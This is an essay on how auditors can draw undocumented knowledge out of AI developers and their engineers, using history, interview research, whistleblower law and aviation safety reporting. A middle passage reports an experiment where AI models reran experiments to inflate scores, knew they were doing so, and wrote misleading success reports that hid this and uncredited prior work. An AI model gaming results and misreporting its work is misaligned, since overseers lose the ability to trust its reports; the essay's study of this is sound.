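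Shankar and colleagues also noticed that engineers sometimes tried many things, kept what worked and only then looked for an explanation. The engineer may sincerely believe the explanation, and it may be correct, but it was not the reason for the change. A questioner should therefore first ask what else the engineer tried, and then ask why the chosen method works.

These interviews predate ChatGPT, and most of the systems were much smaller than today's leading models. The pressures interviewees described have probably grown since, though AI agents can now do some of the writing that engineers had no time for.

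One company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Those that took part had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect information from different internal teams and check what they were willing to release. Even a cooperative company may have nobody who knows the answers to all 100 questions. Winkler met this problem on a small scale at Jaluit, where he had to go from Nelu to Lojak and then to Laumanuan.

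Companies also find it easier to document what they can count. OpenAI admits in its September report that the amount of code its researchers write is relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. A developer can publish many accurate figures like this without explaining any of its decisions. Engineers also have reasons to keep quiet, including the confidentiality agreements they sign.

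### In a file, in someone's head, or nowhere

A fact missing from a system card may be in an internal file, in an engineer's memory or unknown to everyone. An outsider often can't tell which, so he may spend hours interviewing people about something that takes a minute to check in a log, or press an engineer for an explanation that doesn't exist.

The clearest example of knowledge that is recorded but unpublished comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. An outside reader would need permission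 to see this evidence, and interviewing the engineers would not help much unless they had permission to discuss it.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It listed the important items in a table and, for those it could not discuss, gave as much description as Anthropic allowed. A later questioner can use a list like this to see what to ask for. Winkler left nothing comparable for the unexplained sticks on his chart V.

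Other knowledge exists mainly in people's memories. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a project called RLSlow at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. In mid-2023 it produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking about what the results would mean. The results must be on file, but how the two interpreted them and what they decided to do next may never have been written down. Such history explains why a developer pursued one approach and dropped another. It also depends on memory, and Pachocki was writing three years later, when he knew how well the project had turned out.

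Some of what the documents leave out is not known to anyone. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing all of it would have let more people debate the evidence but might not have settled anything. According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this, but had no controlled experiment to prove it.

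A company may have measured the overlap between training data and test questions and kept the result private, an engineer may have a rough idea of it from working with the data, or nobody may have checked. How far to trust a test score depends heavily on which of these is true. A questioner can find out by asking whether anyone has measured the overlap, who did it and where the result is, before asking how large it is. An engineer who is asked for a number first may feel obliged to supply one.

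### When AI agents do the work

All of this assumes that a person made the decision, which is less and less true at the leading developers because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with computer tools) now do much of the work. According to OpenAI's September report, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans.

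OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the company's figures in November. The Rundown AI's summary puts agent work at 5.7 such days per researcher per day. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

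Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by acknowledging that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

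In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer can later tell an auditor that he approved the repair, but he may know little about the fault or the other repairs Claude considered. He is a little like a chief who could authorise the teaching of navigation without having mastered it.

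Even the ideas behind a model may no longer come only from people. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. If an auditor asks why OpenAI trained that model as it did, part of the answer may be in Codex's output rather than in any researcher's memory.

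The auditor could question the agent, but a new session of the same model has no memory of the old one unless the developer has saved notes or a transcript for it to read. Without them, the model can only reconstruct a plausible reason for a decision. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers sometimes do the same, although the engineers were present when the decision was made.

The agent's own report is not a safe substitute, as an experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows. Owen and Bye describe how Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing on graphics processors and asked them to invent a new post-training method. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization in a paper the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training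 and excluded the gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. They had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing and only for some of the measures. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. One of Collins's laser scientists admitted to something similar, telling the truth but not the whole of it.

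The transcripts revealed far more. They showed that both models had recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). No questioner has had a record like this of what a navigator or an engineer was thinking as he worked. If developers keep the transcripts, and if a model's written reasoning matches what it does, an auditor could learn more about an agent's decision than about a human one.

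A later attempt at the same task also left evidence of abandoned work. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen SDPO in its training data, tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. GPT-6 Astra did better by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it didn't mention where the idea came from. The researchers could tell it was using SDPO because the model had searched the code for the method's name.

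This was one task, and both the original models have successors, but the remedy does not depend on how capable the models are. An auditor should ask for the transcript and the full list of runs, and treat the agent's summary as a guide to them. A single researcher's agents now do several days' work in a day, so the auditor will probably have to use other AI models to search the transcripts, and should check a sample of what they find.

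Agents may also help to draw out people's undocumented knowledge. From January to July 2026, people at OpenAI intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention often means that someone noticed a mistake or supplied something the agent lacked. Naur's group A could explain its compiler once group B had made a bad proposal, and agents often make such proposals. If a developer kept these corrections and noted what prompted them, it would have a better record of its researchers' judgement than interviews could provide.

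Other records may be shrinking. Teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped its office hours. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently because agents now answer them. Those posts showed which parts of the system confused people and who knew how to fix them. The same questions may still be recorded in conversations with agents, but colleagues are less likely to see them there.

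Human judgement still seems to matter most in deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) likewise found in two case studies that agents managed the engineering but not the research. So for now an auditor should ask people about the choice of direction and read the agents' transcripts to learn how the work was done. That division may not last. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

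### New staff and new models

An engineer who leaves takes with him whatever he hasn't written down, and rapid hiring can have a similar effect because newcomers outnumber the people who remember earlier decisions. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 said that few people there understood its very large shared codebase as a whole, partly because so many of the staff were new. Naur would have said that such a program was in danger of dying even while it ran well. There are no good public figures on how many people leave the teams that build particular models. Only three of the 13 companies in the Index, AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, published a chart of how those teams were organised, so an outsider may not know whom to look for.

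Developers replace their models quickly, which makes the problem worse. On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By mid-November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed two newer models at the top.

Careful outside work takes longer than that. The Transparency Index took about a year and covered the models that companies regarded as their flagships in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. It appeared in December, when *AI Transparency Atlas* was already reviewing the documents for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. Owen and Bye had the same difficulty, as new models came out after they built their task and before they finished writing it up.

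Winkler could leave for more than a year after his first failure without losing his chance to learn, because the swells stayed the same and Lojak still knew what he had known. An auditor who returned to an AI developer after 16 months would find a different model in use, and the engineers who had trained the old one would be busy with its successors or working elsewhere. It would be better to ask while the work is under way, starting with the abandoned runs and late changes, since people have little reason to remember them once the model is finished.

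## Why holders keep silent and what makes them speak

An auditor who asks early enough still needs an engineer who is willing and free to answer. Winkler had the same problem at Jaluit and tried several remedies at once, so we can't tell from his success which of them worked. Later experiments on interviewing test the remedies separately, though mostly with students playing a role.

### Trust, payment, pressure and trickery

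A holder trusts a questioner when he expects that his answers will not harm him or the people he is loyal to, and that expectation is why he speaks. The other ways of getting him to speak do not depend on trust.

| Means | What it changes for the holder | Example at Jaluit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | What he expects to happen after he speaks | Nelu talks freely to Kessler | A willing informant may still know too little |
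| Payment | What he gains by answering | Lojak's coat | It rewards an invented answer as well as a true one |
| Pressure | What his silence costs him | A warship captain asks, with the governor's backing | He may say just enough to end the session |
| Trickery | What he believes he is giving away | Lojak hears that Nelu has told everything | It may fail once he finds out |

One way to tell trust from trickery is to ask whether the holder would still have spoken if he had known what the questioner knew and wanted. Nelu probably would have, but Lojak might not have if he had known how much of Nelu's account Winkler had crossed out.

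Real cases are rarely pure, and even Nelu spoke partly out of duty to a man who was his brother by custom.

### Trusting the expert

Trust also runs from the questioner to the holder, and Collins studied this kind of trust among physicists measuring sapphire. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about 5 × 10⁷.

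The difference is easy to see on a chart recorder. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibration falls to about 37% of the starting value after Q/(πf) seconds. The small samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so this takes about 13 minutes with a Q of 10⁸ and less than three with a Q of 2 × 10⁷. Nearly every mistake, such as a thread that rubs or a clamp that slips, drains energy and makes the result too low. Western physicists therefore had some reason to believe the Russian figures. But they also suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and the Russians did not clear this up.

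In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but a few days of watching how carefully the Russians worked had convinced the Glasgow group. Over three more weeks the group tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal Chekhov had left behind, and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. They wrote to Chekhov, who checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group still believed him. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 10⁸.

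The group learned things from Chekhov's visits that were not in the published work. He kept making tiny changes to the set-up for days after a less patient physicist would have accepted the reading. A Russian book had mentioned that a fatty film on the silk thread was important, but the group had to see how much to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

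The Glasgow group trusted the Russians, so they kept working through failures that would otherwise have been a good reason to stop. They would have kept going even if the Russians had been wrong, and Chekhov was in fact wrong about one crystal. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, so the visits were not the only route to success. This is a single case with no comparison, so it can't show how much trust helps, and it doesn't explain why the Russians were willing to share.

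Collins says experimenters should publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, a practice that would also suit AI developers. If an outside team fails to reproduce a developer's safety fix in five attempts, it needs to know whether the developer's own engineers took three attempts or three hundred.

### Does a friendly manner help?

Interview researchers call a comfortable working relationship between questioner and informant "rapport". It requires less of the informant than trust does, since people often enjoy talking to someone they would not confide in. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of research on interviewing, recommends adding a second interviewer who simply nods and smiles, because this makes the setting more comfortable and the interviewee more willing to give information.

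Evidence from real police work is hard to interpret. May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, discusses surveys of convicted people. Those who had confessed remembered their interviewers as more humane and less domineering than did those who had denied the crime. The humane manner may have led to the confessions, but May points out that interviewers may also become more humane once a suspect has confessed.

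Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know who is guilty. May describes two meta-analyses (pooled results of earlier studies) that compare information-gathering interviews with accusatory ones, which aim at a confession. In the laboratory, both styles produced more true confessions than direct questions did, but only the accusatory style also produced more false ones. That is a good reason to avoid pressure, but a confession is a poor proxy for an explanation of a chart or a training run.

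An experiment with 88 participants comes closer, because it counted new information. They committed a mock crime and then claimed to be innocent. In two groups, the interviewer let the suspect give an account before presenting evidence that contradicted it, either confrontationally or without judgement. In a third, the interviewer disclosed the evidence early. According to *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, interview style accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much new information people gave (partial η² = 0.08).

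The non-judgemental version brought out more information than early disclosure did (p = 0.037). But it did not differ significantly from the confrontational version, so the experiment does not show that the gentler manner caused the improvement. When the researchers combined the two versions, suspects gave an average of 4.9 new items, compared with 3.8 after early disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.081).

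So the case for a friendly manner is modest, though being friendly takes almost no effort. None of these experiments tests a situation like Kessler's, because a laboratory can't reproduce a ten-year friendship between a student and the interviewer.

### Seeming to know already

Hanns Scharff, who questioned Allied prisoners for Germany in the Second World War, noticed that they saw no point in holding back what he already knew, and he built a method on this. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, divide it into five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, asks few questions, sets out what he already knows, offers claims for the source to confirm or deny, and treats new information as already known or unimportant.

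In the usual experiment, a student plays a source who knows something about a planned terrorist attack. The source sympathises with the plotters but needs help from the police, so must reveal neither too much nor too little. Interviewers use the Scharff technique with some sources and ask others direct questions.

Luke (2020), in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, concluded that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem better informed and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed. Individual studies differ on the first effect. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, 66 students each had three interviews, and the technique produced more new information across all three combined. But Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman, in *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, interviewed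 180 people who had prepared in groups of three and found no difference in new information.

Results with professionals are mixed too. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of 64 Norwegian police handlers, and the trained half collected more information than the untrained half. In a similar trial with 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers, sources gave the trained officers an average of 4.9 new items and the untrained ones 4.2, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14, η² = 0.06).

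The officers' sources differed much more in what they thought they had revealed. Those interviewed by trained officers believed they had revealed 5.4 new items, which was close to the true figure. Those interviewed by untrained officers believed they had revealed 7.3 but had actually revealed 4.2. The technique seems to change a source's impression of the interview more reliably than it changes what he reveals.

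May and Granhag also tested how an interviewer should begin. In two experiments with 60 people each, some interviewers announced that they already had most of the important information, and others simply started presenting it. The people who heard no announcement thought the interviewer knew more, and they searched less for gaps in his knowledge. By this standard Winkler and Kessler chose the weaker opening with Lojak, unless they also repeated what Nelu had said. It worked anyway, perhaps because Lojak would not be the first to break the secret if Nelu had already spoken. The experiments did not test this.

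Using the technique on engineers raises two objections. The first is that the experiments tested only concealed knowledge, since the students had learned a list of facts shortly before the interview. The experiments cannot show whether the technique would draw out tacit knowledge, or knowledge whose importance the engineer has not noticed. The second is that several of the tactics are meant to mislead. An auditor has to come back, and an engineer who discovers that he gave away more than he intended will probably warn his colleagues. The military officers' sources were equally willing to talk again whichever kind of interview they had, but they said so before the researchers explained the technique to them.

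An auditor can use one honest part of the method, which is to set out what he knows, admit what he does not, and invite corrections. May and Granhag cite earlier experiments in which presenting known facts before an open question drew out more information than the question alone. The trial with military officers found no such link (r = 0.10), so the benefit is uncertain, but the approach does the engineer no harm.

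### Why engineers say nothing

*Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* treats silence as the result of a conflict between goals. A person who informs on a drug gang makes his neighbourhood safer but exposes himself to revenge. An AI engineer can face a similar conflict over more ordinary information. If he describes an abandoned training run, he may help outsiders judge the model, but he may also help a competitor avoid the same mistake.

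Trade-secret law covers some knowledge that would help a competitor. In the United States, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It can include the knowledge that an expensive method does not work. Details of the abandoned runs that system cards leave out may therefore be trade secrets.

Confidentiality agreements turn this protection into a personal promise, which may still bind engineers after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign a confidential agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said that it would not enforce these terms and released former staff from them. Such an agreement can discourage people from speaking even if the company never takes anyone to court.

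Fear of liability can stop people from writing things down. When a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, he criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Engineers at any large AI developer also know that a lawyer may read their messages aloud in court. Knowledge that stays in conversation for this reason is both undocumented and concealed, and an interviewer who takes notes creates the kind of record that people were trying to avoid.

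Loyalty and fear for one's job are harder to document. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks from AI. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Loyalty may matter more than fear in ordinary conversation, since an engineer who describes a failed experiment is usually also describing a colleague's work.

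A developer can release an engineer from a confidentiality agreement with a letter, but loyalty and fear are harder to remove and may still lead the engineer to give the safest version of what happened.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, contains whistleblower rules for developers of the most advanced models. These developers may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, and may not punish them for reporting one. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation.

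The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who filters training data may fall outside it. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not conversations with a journalist or an independent researcher. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

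Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive also protects contractors and former staff.

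All these laws are written for people who have something to accuse their company of. Most undocumented knowledge gives no grounds for an accusation. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update knew of no crime or looming catastrophe, and neither does an engineer who remembers why the team chose one data mixture over another. A whistleblower law would likewise do nothing for a Marshallese apprentice who wanted to explain a stick chart.

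If the law were widened to protect every disclosure that an engineer thought useful, developers would probably give fewer people access to sensitive work, and auditors would then have fewer people to ask.

### How aviation collects mistakes

Aviation has a system for people who have information to report but no one to accuse. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

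The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is still running.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. An analyst may telephone for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, removes names from the rest and adds the account to a public database. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter. It also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers by other means if the violation was unintentional, the person filed a report within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. Neither protection covers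 accidents or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is strong evidence that people will volunteer their mistakes when speaking is safer than keeping quiet, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control have contributed, and nobody ran a comparison without the reports. Analysts also cannot work out how common a problem is from the number of reports, because people choose what to send.

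A similar reporting system for AI developers would suit late fixes, near misses and tests that gave misleading results. The telephone call is especially valuable because an analyst who has read many other reports can ask about something the reporter did not think to mention. The nearest equivalent at Jaluit was de Brum's private conversation with Laumanuan, but de Brum could not protect Laumanuan afterwards.

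Copying the system would not be simple. A pilot mainly needs protection from the regulator, but an AI engineer needs it from his employer, so a public agency's promise not to punish him would not be enough. The law would have to stop the developer from enforcing its confidentiality agreement or trying to find out who had filed a report. Removing names also works less well in a small field. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, but perhaps five people know why a particular training run failed, and their managers could guess which of them had talked. The agency might therefore have to keep some reports private and publish only findings common to several developers.

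### Who may give the knowledge away?

An engineer with nothing to fear may still have no right to speak for others who have a claim on what he knows. Marshallese navigators who wanted to revive their art after 2000 had to deal with this problem openly. Earnshaw, in *Reviving the ancient skill of navigation*, reports that in 2014 chiefs still controlled who could learn it.

Korent Joel's grandfather had taught him in secret, without a chief's permission, so Joel had never been free to pass on what he knew. Genz writes that before the research began, Joel got his chief's permission to teach Alson Kelen, a relative, so that the knowledge would at first stay in the family. The chief also let the two men bring in outside researchers, so much of the knowledge would eventually be published.

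Even with permission, not everyone was willing to share what they knew. One of Joel's relatives owned a handwritten or locally produced book said to contain the whole system, compiled from several navigators who had since died. He refused to show it and told Joel he would take it to his grave. When Genz and Kelen flew to another atoll in April 2006 to see an elder whose chief had asked him to help, the people who met the plane were openly hostile. One of them remarked that the visitors would learn the islanders' knowledge and leave. The elder agreed to teach them only after he learned that Joel was directing the project, and he insisted on adopting both men into his family first. On that atoll, only the chief was supposed to know who the navigators were.

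Elders who had agreed to take part still avoided discussing navigation in front of each other. They spoke most freely when Genz was at sea with only one of them. Sharing what they knew raised their standing with the public but lowered it among other navigators and within their own families. An engineer who talks to auditors might likewise lose standing among his colleagues, so it would be better for an auditor to interview him alone.

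A chief's permission could also put pressure on elders. Once the chiefs had approved the project, an elder who kept silent risked damaging his relationship with his own chief. Staff are in much the same position when a developer tells them to cooperate with an audit, so the auditor should not treat their attendance as consent.

Winkler's inquiry raises the harder problem of consent under foreign rule. Batchelor sees the collecting of charts as part of a colonial order that relied on warships and coerced plantation labour. Colonial scholars turned personal, changeable knowledge into a fixed form that a government could use, which Batchelor counts as "epistemic violence". He also links the earliest surviving set of charts to the typhoon of 1875, when an eight-foot storm surge emptied Kwajalein and people on Jaluit feared famine. Charts that chiefs had closely guarded may have begun to leave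 the islands because of that disaster, in which case their departure is little evidence that their owners gave them up willingly.

Batchelor adds that a German colonial atlas included Winkler's findings in 1897, before he had published them. That date is hard to reconcile with Winkler's own account, in which he got his explanation only in the last weeks of that year. The broader criticism doesn't depend on the date. Lojak and the others could refuse to answer, and sometimes did, but the man questioning them was the captain of a warship. There is also no sign that Winkler asked for the chiefs' consent to publish.

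This criticism applies only in part to someone questioning an AI developer. The developer is usually richer and better advised than the auditor, and a regulator in a democracy acts for people whom the system may affect. Users of an AI system also have a much better claim to know how it fails than Germans had to Marshallese navigation, which put nobody in Berlin at risk and to which their only claim was curiosity. But an individual engineer, unlike the company, can be as exposed as Laumanuan was, caught between his employer and an official.

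His duties can also conflict. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, puts the public good first. Members should also keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they should disclose it only to the appropriate authorities. This leaves most ordinary undocumented knowledge under the employer's control. An auditor who wants it should normally get the company's permission or use a legal power to demand it, rather than tempt an individual to break a promise.

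Inducements are not always wrong, however. Joel gained a good deal from working with Genz. The researchers helped him complete the training that American nuclear tests had interrupted, and he and Kelen became co-authors of the 2009 article on wave navigation. He also made the test voyage he had missed as a young man, and his chief then gave him the title of *ri-meto*, or navigator. Unlike Lojak's coat, the title depended on finding the island, and under the traditional rules an apprentice who got lost on the voyage could never try again.

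## Questions that bring out what experts do not think to say

Even experts who are willing and free to talk leave a lot out, because with practice they stop noticing many of the steps and choices a beginner would need to hear about. Researchers have measured how much experts omit, mostly by studying surgeons, and interviewers have developed several ways to recover some of it.

### How much surgeons leave out

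For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons in Los Angeles, each teaching junior doctors how to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could.

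The lead researcher then interviewed each surgeon using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what an expert notices and decides as well as what he does. The interviewer reviewed the films and asked probing questions about the difficult parts. The team used the answers to list 26 essential steps and 14 decisions (the article also says 16), then checked the films again to see how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

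| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained well enough to show how | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One step was to pass the instrument through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel. A surgeon could name that step without helping anyone who had never done it, much as a system card can report that engineers filtered the training data. One decision on the list was how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm.

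The surgeons might have kept things simple for the beginners, so the researchers also asked each surgeon to describe the procedure again afterwards and add anything they had missed. Sullivan and colleagues report that the surgeons still could not state everything on the lists.

The study's weak point is its lists, which came from interviews with the same three surgeons. The interviews were therefore bound to look complete, and a surgeon who worked differently from the other two would count as having forgotten something. The researchers had found no agreed standard for the procedure, and only one person analysed the interviews.

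*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reduces this problem. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching the cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the airway through the front of the neck, and interviewed three more to help establish a list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the items of medical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. In later interviews designed to bring out this knowledge, the teachers described 44% of the whole list without help and 66% with prompting, so about a third was still missing.

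In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, while an interview using cognitive task analysis produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, and he or she may just have been good at explaining.

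Clark and Sullivan both worked on several of these studies, but a different group, in Toronto, also found that surgeons leave out steps. In *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) studied five simple skills, including stitching a wound and numbing a finger. Each surgeon omitted an average of 27% to 40% of the steps, depending on the skill. This is less than in the Los Angeles studies, perhaps because the tasks were easier, but it is still a lot for tasks that surgeons do routinely.

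### What a second and third expert add

Yeung and colleagues recorded three surgeons for each skill and merged their accounts into one list of steps. On average, a single surgeon mentioned between 60% and 73% of the steps on the merged list. Only 30% to 48% of the steps appeared in all three accounts.

The merged list might still be incomplete. By a rough calculation, if each of three surgeons independently mentioned a random 60% of the steps, all three would mention 0.6³, or about 22%, of them, and at 73% the overlap would be about 39%. The real overlap was higher at both ends of the range. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same skills, the surgeons tended to mention the same steps and leave out the same ones. Some steps may then be missing from all three accounts, and they would be missing from the merged list too.

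Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that two to five experts are enough, but did not know whether this held for surgery. They also warn that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of concentrated expertise.

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) give the fullest version of the procedure in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the cricothyrotomy. Each surgeon explained the goal, the equipment, the main steps, when to operate and when not to, the conditions for choosing each alternative, and how to tell that the operation had succeeded. The researchers wrote up each interview and sent it to that surgeon for correction. They then merged the corrected versions and sent the result to all six surgeons for another round of correction.

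They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a course based on this document or to the usual course. Those who took the new course scored 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for the others (p = 0.006). The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test. The practical result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the examiners' checklist and the new course's practice aid came from the same document. One of the six surgeons also taught the new course.

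### The critical decision method

Many of the things the surgeons left out were decisions. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues were studying fire commanders in the 1980s when they developed a method for recovering decisions, which they call the critical decision method.

The questioning method starts from a finding in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) that experienced commanders usually recognised a situation as typical and took the usual action. If they had time, they first imagined carrying the action out, and changed or dropped it if it would not work. One officer, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three pieces of equipment one at a time without comparing them. He thought of the standard harness and saw that it would fail, rejected a second piece of rescue equipment for the same reason, and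 settled on a ladder belt.

An interviewer who asks such a person why he preferred one option to the others is therefore asking about a comparison that may never have taken place. The expert will probably supply a sensible reason anyway. The critical decision method avoids this by asking what he saw and did on a particular day:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer looks for a real event, preferably from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Errors are also good material.
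2. **Hear the whole story.** The expert tells it from beginning to end, with almost no interruptions. This puts the interviewer in the position of a listener and not an interrogator.
3. **Build a timeline.** The two of them work out what happened when, and what the expert knew at each point. He often draws a map as well.
4. **Probe each decision.** The interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what he was trying to achieve, whether the case reminded him of an earlier one, what else he could have done, and where a less experienced person would have gone wrong.
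5. **Vary the facts.** The interviewer asks what would have happened if the expert had not acted, or if some detail had been different.

Besides putting the story in order, the timeline can show where the expert has left something out. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to the older method that Klein's team started from, advises interviewers to record thoughts on the timeline as well as outward events such as alarms. If the expert changed his plan at a point where the timeline shows no new information, he must have noticed something he hasn't mentioned yet.

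The probes bring out what a general description of the job would probably miss. Commanders judged the heat of a fire from the colour of the smoke. One had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street after its supports burned away. Paramedics described how they could recognise heart attacks before the standard symptoms appeared, and their answers became the basis for a training video.

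The method has also been applied to work much closer to that of AI engineers. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, from Bell Labs, describes its use with programmers who were expert at finding faults in complex computer systems.

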